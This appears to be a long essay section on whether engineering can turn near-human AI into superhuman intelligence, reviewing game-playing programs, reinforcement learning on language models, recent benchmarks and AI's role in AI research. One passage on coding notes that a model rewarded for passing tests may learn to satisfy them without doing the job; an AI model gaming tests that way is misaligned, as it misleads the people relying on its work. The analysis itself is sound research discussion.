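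Selmer Bringsjord's objection also came from the theory of computation. He argued that machines in one computational class can't create machines in a higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for improvement within it. Igor Aleksander held that nobody can design a mind better than a human one without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning all avoid that requirement. The later success of language models supports him, at least up to the level of ability they have reached, because their developers had nothing like a complete psychology.

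*The Singularity, Again* reports the philosopher Ned Block's suggestion that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. If it is, making a machine better at geometry may not improve its judgement of character, and there may be no single ability whose improvement would lift all the others. That would count against an intelligence explosion, but it would be less of a problem for engineers, who are used to products with many parts and can improve them one at a time. The work would cost more, though, and they might overlook some of the tricks.

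A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley challenged this reasoning with a parallel argument. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, that "superteacher" could train even better teachers, because teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". People have been training teachers for a very long time without causing one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of pupils' brains would eventually slow the improvement. Engineers, unlike teachers, can build a larger network if the current one is too small to learn what they want to teach it.

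### Faster machines, and more of them

Even if the method stops at human level, the engineers can still buy faster chips and run more copies. Chalmers thought this might be nearly enough for superhuman intelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, and considered it at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

Hall's thousandfold speed-up in ten years assumes that speed doubles every year. If it doubles every 18 months instead, ten years gives a factor of about 100. Hall's machine would produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks, while a machine running at 100 times human speed would take about five months, which is still extraordinary.

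Chalmers's being is much further off. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to fit five years of thinking into one second, even hundreds of minds running in parallel would each have to think 158 million times as fast as a person. That would take 27 doublings, or about 41 years if each takes 18 months. The Manhattan Project's engineers also had to build enormous plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, and faster thinking would not have made those plants run any faster.

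A very fast human-level mind would be superhuman on any test with a deadline, but not on a test without one. A machine with the legal ability of a competent solicitor and a thousand times the speed could read every relevant case before tomorrow's hearing, which no human lawyer can do, but given unlimited time it would do no better than the solicitor. In his first paper, Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so for him extra speed alone never turns AI into AI+. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter doubted that anyone could easily draw the boundary between the two. Chalmers came to agree, and proposed separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which count as intelligence.

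If superhuman intelligence means ability well beyond the best humans, a fast copy of an average adult doesn't have it. Hall notes that people generally credit Newton and Einstein with seeing things that ordinary people couldn't, however long they took. A fast copy of Einstein, however, would start at the top of the human range in physics and could do a century of work in a year even at only 100 times human speed, which should count as superhuman physics. Speed can't bring a system up to the level of the best people, so it helps most after engineers have done that by other means.

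A thousand exact copies of a machine can try a thousand approaches at once, but they would start with the same habits and blind spots. That makes them more like a single mind than a thousand scientists, and Hall worried that a single mind, even with unlimited memory and lifespan, might become so set in its ways that it stopped finding anything new. He trusted the scientific community partly because its members disagree, as Alfred Wegener did when he argued for continental drift against the prevailing view in his field. The engineers would have to make the copies differ, perhaps by training them on different material or rewarding them for different approaches. They could then test whether the variety had helped by giving the group problems that exact copies of the original cannot solve, regardless of how many work on them or for how long.

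## Whether human performance is a ceiling: imitation, self-play and the record in games

Whether anything special happens at human level (premise 4) depends on the method, as the example of the emulated mathematician showed. The best evidence comes from methods that engineers have already pushed through the human range, the span of performance on a task from a weak or average human to the best one. Programs have crossed this range most clearly in board games, where ratings make progress easy to follow.

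### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he draws a long scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. He puts the village idiot next to Einstein because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments. When he showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

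If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that improves steadily will go from dull to brilliant very quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, presents the argument that the AI will be superhuman "before you notice it's nearly human", and then questions it.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the range is wide. It cites a 1957 finding that a laboratory's best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its worst, and a mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero while one scored 100. AI Impacts also doubts that the similarity of human brains makes it easy to get from one level of intelligence to another. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part doesn't make it better. If harmful mutations explain much of the difference between people, Einstein may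 have had fewer of them than most, which doesn't help an engineer whose prototype is limited for other reasons.

In October 2020 AI Impacts published a series of short reports called *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*, each on one task. Its reports on chess, English draughts, Go and image classification give these dates:

| Task | Programs reach beginner level | Programs match or pass the best human measured | Years |
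|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. In 1994 the draughts champion Marion Tinsley drew six games with the program Chinook before withdrawing because of illness, so Chinook did not beat him. For image classification, AI Impacts based its beginner level on five people who tried the task, and its expert level on one person who had practised and still got 5.1% of the images wrong. Someone who trained for years might do better, which would widen the range. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) estimated that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

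These figures count against the claim in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) that AI tends to pass human level quickly once it gets there. The paper's example was Go, where programs went from strong amateur to superhuman in a few months. But programs had already spent decades within the human range, improving from beginner to strong amateur.

Programs may cross the human range this slowly partly because their abilities are uneven. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that reacts faster than any human driver but handles ice or an animal in the road poorly. Its overall score can stay within the human range for years, although hardly any of its separate abilities are at human level. Unevenness also makes it hard to place whole minds on Yudkowsky's line. *Artificial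 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence assume that intelligences can be ranked.

Progress did not end at the level of the best human in any of the four tasks. In draughts it did end later, in one sense, when researchers worked out in 2007 how to guarantee at least a draw. That limit comes from the game and lies above human level. The sample is biased, though, because a task on which programs had got stuck halfway would have no finishing date to put in the table.

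A wide range is compatible with premise 4, but human engineers would have more work to do (premise 5), and Chalmers's extendible method would have to extend further.

### Chess, 1957 to 2020

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Beginners are rated about 800. The highest rating a person had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014.

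The first complete chess program, which Alex Bernstein and his colleagues wrote in 1957, had a rating of roughly 800, though AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of that figure. Most later programs tried every legal move, every reply and so on, then scored the positions they reached with a formula that programmers had written. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves by each side means 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Programmers learned to skip lines of play that couldn't affect the choice of move. In the best case, this left fewer than 90,000 positions to score. They also improved the scoring formulas and used faster computers.

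IBM's Deep Blue is a good example of this routine. In February 1996 Kasparov beat it 4–2. The engineers then designed a new chip that recognised more features of a position, roughly doubled the machine's speed, and had grandmasters play against it to expose its weaknesses. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. A close match over six games doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the better player, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, above Kasparov's best of 2,851. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3,558.

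On these figures, programs gained about 43 rating points a year as they rose from beginner to champion level, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The comparison with people is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but nothing suggests a slowdown at human level.

Chess is probably the closest engineers have come to doing what Voss and Yudkowsky had in mind, though only in one task. The engineers had written the scoring formula themselves, so when they found a position it misjudged, they could correct the formula. It is hard to tell how much these corrections contributed to the programs' success, because computers became enormously faster over the same decades, and Sutton credited search.

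### Go, October 2015 to October 2017

Go programs lagged behind because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a good formula for scoring positions. From 2006, programmers instead had the computer play thousands of partly random games to the end and favour the moves that won most often. This took programs to strong amateur level.

The company DeepMind then built AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe four stages:

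1. They trained a policy network, which suggests moves, to predict what strong human players did in 30 million positions. It was right 57.0% of the time.
2. They had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. It then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They trained a value network to predict the winner from positions in games of this kind.
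4. They combined the networks with a search, which used the policy network to pick moves worth exploring and the value network to help judge where they led.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Over the next two years its engineers rebuilt it three times. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rated all four versions in one internal tournament, so their ratings can be compared with each other but not with the chess ratings.

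| Version | What the engineers changed | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | The four stages above | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Larger networks, with a value network trained on games by the full program | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | A new network design and a new way of learning from search | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
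| AlphaGo Zero | No human games and no hand-made features | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, announced October 2017 | 5,185 |

After AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, the engineers built AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 1,446 Elo points higher. The extra strength didn't come from more hardware during play, since AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised chips and AlphaGo Lee used 48.

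They also trained four networks on the same set of games to measure which changes mattered. Residual connections, which let information bypass some layers, added over 600 points. Engineers had developed these connections for recognising images. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The designers could explain these gains in general terms, such as more efficient computation, but they hadn't traced a bad move to a faulty weight and repaired it.

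### How a program can outplay the people it copies

A network that learns by imitation gets a perfect score for doing exactly what the person did, including the mistakes, so one that perfectly imitates a mediocre chess player will play no better than that player. Language models might stop at human level for the same reason.

The limit isn't quite that strict. A paper may report in one line the result of an experiment that took its authors five years, and a model that could predict the result without the experiment would be doing something they couldn't. But learning people's habits is usually a much easier way for a model to lower its loss, so engineers need a more dependable method of surpassing the best humans, and there are at least three.

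The cheapest is to average out people's individual errors. A model gives each possible move a probability, p(a), and engineers can sharpen those probabilities with a setting called temperature, τ:

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all possible moves b. Suppose 55% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among three blunders. A perfect imitator then finds the best move 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 82% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. Lowering the temperature works like a vote, because it favours the most common move over the players' scattered mistakes.

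*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training transformers on records of human chess games. At a temperature close to zero, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity in the games, which fits the voting explanation, because voting helps only if players make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap and 30% see it, lowering the temperature makes the model fall for it every time. The models that improved also reached only about 1,500, an ordinary rating for a club player, so the experiment shows that a model can outplay the people it imitates, but not that it can outplay the best humans.

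A second way is search. AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. With search, it was rated 5,185. The complete program was therefore superhuman mostly because it could try moves out before choosing one. This is possible in Go because a computer can calculate exactly what position each move leads to.

The third way, reinforcement learning from a result that a program can check, made the network itself stronger. AlphaGo Zero combined it with search in a loop. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search runs 1,600 simulations, discovers that A loses several stones, and visits the three moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times. That gives new probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. The program picks its move from these, plays the game to the end against itself and records the winner.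 The training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it.
- π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's own.
- θ stands for all the weights. The last term keeps them small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

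When a similar position next comes up, the network favours B immediately, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. Neither the search nor the winner of the game depends on what a human would have done, so nothing in the loop pulls the network towards human level.

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human players. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting training.

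Human games can still be useful for training. AlphaGo Master started from them and went far beyond any human because its later training rewarded winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was rated 327 Elo points higher, but that gain can't all be attributed to dropping human games, because the engineers removed the hand-made features at the same time.

DeepMind soon applied the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which reached superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training in each. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum post, argues that such training runs shouldn't count as fast crossings of the human range, because the first programs to play chess or Go at a low human level were decades older. The post is right about how long engineers took to find the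 method, but once they had it, their programs passed human level with little delay.

AlphaZero generated its own training games, but it did not design its successor. People chose the network, the search and the learning rule, so its development was ordinary engineering.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. If it works as it did in Go, it should take the models beyond the human text they started from. Yue and colleagues doubted this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared trained models with the base models they came from, using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,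 then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90% but lowers it on the hard one to zero. With a single attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 15.5%. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

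Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. The trained models scored higher than the base models when k was small, but lower when it was large. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained ones used, so the researchers concluded that training had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning. But engineers building the strongest model yet have no stronger model to distill from.

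A high pass@k can partly reflect luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has about a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Being able to produce an answer eventually is also a weak ability. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so it could in principle have played a champion's game from the start. With 250 options at each turn, its chance of getting 100 particular moves right was about 1 in 10²⁴⁰. Training only raised the probability of good moves, and the result was superhuman play. Making rare successes dependable can therefore create a new ability, especially in tasks with many steps. The more serious part of Yue's finding is that training made some problems harder to solve, since a system that stops trying unusual approaches may never find the ones that would let it surpass its teachers.

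Within weeks, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia replied with *ProRL*, which argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and took measures to stop it from settling too early on a few approaches. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model was weak. On some tasks the base model already did well, the training did little or nothing to expand the range of problems it could solve.

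*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which generally means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A curriculum plausibly helps because a model earns no reward for a problem it never solves, but after mastering an easier version it may start to succeed occasionally on the hard one. Self-play provides such a curriculum automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

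These results are compatible if short training on a narrow set of problems mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, while longer and more varied training sometimes adds new ones. The ceiling would then depend on how engineers train the model, which is encouraging for premise 4, but a small model solving logic puzzles is far less capable than the best humans.

### Amateurs against superhuman Go programs

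The Go results have a serious weakness. KataGo learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it wasn't good at Go in general.

Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then to surround it. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Such rings had almost never appeared in self-play, because making them gave neither side an advantage.

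This fault has been hard to fix, though it seems ideal for diagnosis and repair. The engineers knew which positions went wrong, could generate any number of them, and could score the results exactly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, alternating between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three, usually with a variation on the ring.

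The designer in the maze example could rewrite the faulty rule, whereas KataGo's engineers could add examples but couldn't get the network to reliably learn the general idea behind them. Nobody could write that idea into the network by hand either. This is evidence against premises 1 and 2 for trained networks, even in a task as well defined as Go.

KataGo's blind spots aren't evidence of a ceiling, since it would still beat any professional who played normally. But a chess or Go program plays one opponent at a time under agreed rules, whereas a general system would face many people looking for its blind spots. Engineers who claim such a system is superhuman should have to say whether they mean its usual performance or its performance against someone trying to make it fail.

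### Which work resembles a game

Three features of Go helped AlphaGo Zero's engineers. The rules are exact, so the program could work out what would follow from any move. The scoring is clear, so the program could always determine who had won. And practice requires only electricity and computer time, so the program could play 29 million games in 40 days.

Formal proof is the kind of intellectual work most like these games. A mathematician writes each step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks whether it follows from the earlier ones. The rules are exact, the verdict is clear, and a model can make as many attempts as its developers can pay for. But there is no opponent of the right strength, so someone has to supply problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The checker also can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving. Lenat tried to give AM that judgement with his rules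 of thumb.

Programming with automatic tests is nearly as good. A computer can run a program in seconds and report which tests it passes. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a model rewarded for passing them may learn to satisfy the tests without doing the job. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or too badly organised to maintain. Even so, general systems have, unsurprisingly, made some of their most striking advances in mathematics and coding.

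Most other work is less like a game, though an engineer can simulate a bridge quite accurately. A doctor can't try ten treatments on the same patient and restore her to her original state each time. A company that enters a new market may wait five years to find out whether that was a good idea, and won't know what would have happened if it had stayed out. In law, history or politics, experts may disagree about the result even after they have seen it.

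Developers can still train models on such work by asking people to score the answers. The model can then learn to produce better answers than the judges could, because it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one. But the training then depends on human judgement again, and if the judges mistake an unfamiliar idea for an error, the model will learn to propose something more ordinary.

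## How far engineering has taken general systems, and who did the work

Language models are a closer test of the argument than Go programs, because a single network handles chemistry, law and most other subjects, and engineers have kept improving such networks since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They are the closest existing systems to the argument's near-human prototype. Whether engineers have taken them to human level, or past it, depends on the standard used to judge them.

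### A standard to measure against

McDermott wrote in *Level-headed* (2007) that he didn't believe human-level intelligence is a well-defined goal. He expected the milestones to keep moving as researchers learned more about thinking, and people's esteem for past achievements to change too. (One index credits the article to Charniak and McDermott, but the DBLP bibliography lists McDermott alone, and the abstract is in the first person singular.) He thought it would be fun to have a computer that solved brain teasers as well as the average scientist, but he found it parochial to concentrate on such problems and overlook language, which plays a crucial part in everything people do. He was optimistic that researchers would eventually figure language out, but thought they would need new ideas.

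He was right about the milestones. Engineers have since built machines that use language fluently, and researchers have turned to what the machines still can't do. But a moving goal is mainly a problem for someone who wants a single date when machines reach human level. The claim that engineers could improve a near-human prototype into superhuman intelligence needs only a fixed standard.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. They score a system out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on intelligence tests.

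| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving it accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

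Both models scored zero for storing new information. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it picks up in a conversation disappears afterwards unless other software saves it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets exceptional performance in one area hide the complete absence of ability in another. A system that could never retain anything new could still score 90%, although a person with that condition would need constant care. Multiplying the ten scores would be too harsh, because GPT-5 would get zero, the same as a pocket calculator. The separate scores are more useful to engineers than either total because they show which abilities need work.

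GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics because the standard is what a well-educated adult should know, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. It would have scored much lower by a mathematician's standard.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation per question, later solved six, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

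In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model then solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

The early and late scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. This makes the comparison less exact but can't explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above the early score of 5%.

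OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch was then using, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and five of those were among the withheld 20. Its success rate was therefore 25% on the withheld problems, compared with 11% on the problems OpenAI had access to, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the model had memorised the answers. The numbers are small, though, and Astra would need the same check.

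Astra's score is probably superhuman in one sense. Each problem's author knows the answer, but probably no single mathematician could solve all 43, because the problems draw on different specialities. Mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth solving, which FrontierMath doesn't test.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

The non-profit ARC Prize designs puzzles that people can solve but that are hard for machines. In its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a system plays small computer games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%, both on the same set of games.

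Both tests used the same network but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game state to the model, carries out its moves and determines how much it keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories. This let Astra build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

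The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

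The Standard figure is the right one for a buyer comparing networks from different companies. But engineers may improve any part of a system, so the adapter result counts as evidence for the engineering claim. It is also unusually close to what Voss had in mind. A harness is an ordinary program that people can read and debug, and this one compensates for the model forgetting what it was doing, a weakness its designers could describe in a sentence. It doesn't fix the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, because keeping track of a game is much easier than learning a new job over several months.

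Other models may be capable of similar gains. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two figures are comparable only if both tests used the same games.

On 96% of the levels, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested. This result does not show that it played better than the best people.

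### How long a task a model can finish

A benchmark score says little about whether a model could do a day's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the research non-profit METR updates as it tests new systems, addresses this more directly. METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

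p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- p(t) is the model's chance of completing it.
- h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.
- b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. Those two points imply a logistic slope, b, of about 0.53. On the same curve, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks that take a person 14 minutes or less. An employer who gave it 14-hour jobs would find that it failed about half of them, and would need someone to check which ones.

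The 50% figure also doesn't show whether a model succeeds on half its attempts at each long task, or always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. If the failures are random, engineers can run the model several times and keep an attempt that passes a test. If the model always fails at the same kind of task, they need a better model.

The choice of tasks substantially affects the estimates. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. On the new set, horizons since 2023 have doubled every 131 days. At that rate, the change of tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by as much as almost three months of progress would. A further correction in March lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

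The newest models are too capable for METR's current tasks to measure their time horizons precisely. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable with these tasks. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and a few successes or failures can move the crossing by days. So the trend up to early 2026 is good evidence of rapid improvement, but it can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

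### Two research projects that ended in rejection

In all these tests, someone had already turned the work into scored tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents manage without that help. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model have drifted from the kind it can handle.

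For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented processors for experiments and free use of the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed its papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

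The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap" from a handful of failed attempts.

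The agents also had plenty of warning. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started again, although both had more than half of their credit left.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case their setup had caused the earlier result. This agent made better use of real data, but it spent all its credit in just over two days and again produced a paper with no new contribution.

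The study was small and not blind. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they acknowledge. Nobody gave a capable researcher the same question and six days for comparison. But bias is unlikely to explain why the papers exceeded the conference's page limit and relied on hand-picked examples. A better reason for caution is that newer models have appeared. The team hadn't tested Astra or Claude Opus 5, and couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted that model's abilities in AI research.

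Improving a prototype is largely deciding what to try after an idea has failed, and the agents in these projects couldn't do this. If stronger models fail in the same way, this weakness matters more than any single benchmark to the claim that engineers could improve a prototype into superhuman intelligence.

### Where the systems stand

| Work | Human standard | Best evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
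| Hard mathematics problems with known answers | Specialists in each field | Probably above any one person |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | Median person tested | Above |
| Improving a program against a fixed score | Researchers given 8 to 40 hours | Generally above |
| One-hour software tasks | Skilled professional | About 80% success for Opus 4.6, a model since surpassed |
| Open-ended AI research | Authors of conference papers | Well below for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
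| Learning and retaining new information | Well-educated adult | Zero for GPT-5, with no comparable score for newer models |

Engineers have therefore taken general systems past strong human standards in some kinds of intellectual work, but they haven't produced general superhuman intelligence. This goes further than the game programs did, because one network does all of the work. "Near-human prototype" is still a fair description of the systems overall, although it is an odd one for something that solves research-level mathematics. The systems are far better than most people at some things and worse than a competent trainee at others, whereas Voss and Yudkowsky imagined a mind that was crude throughout and improved throughout. As in games, the superhuman results are mostly in tasks where a program can score the answer quickly.

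### What the companies report about AI's share

This kind of progress counts as ordinary engineering only if people directed it. Most of the evidence on whether they did comes from the companies themselves, and much of it measures activity rather than decisions.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code with several other figures. Anthropic reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and much of the extra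 code may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research is more relevant to who decides. The 2025 models chose better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These results are compatible with the two rejected papers, because choosing well at one point in a project is easier than noticing on the third day that the whole project won't produce anything useful.

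In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. It has not reported a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. If Claude really led a quarter of the research and the pace hardly changed, Claude may have led the easier part, or something else may have limited the pace.

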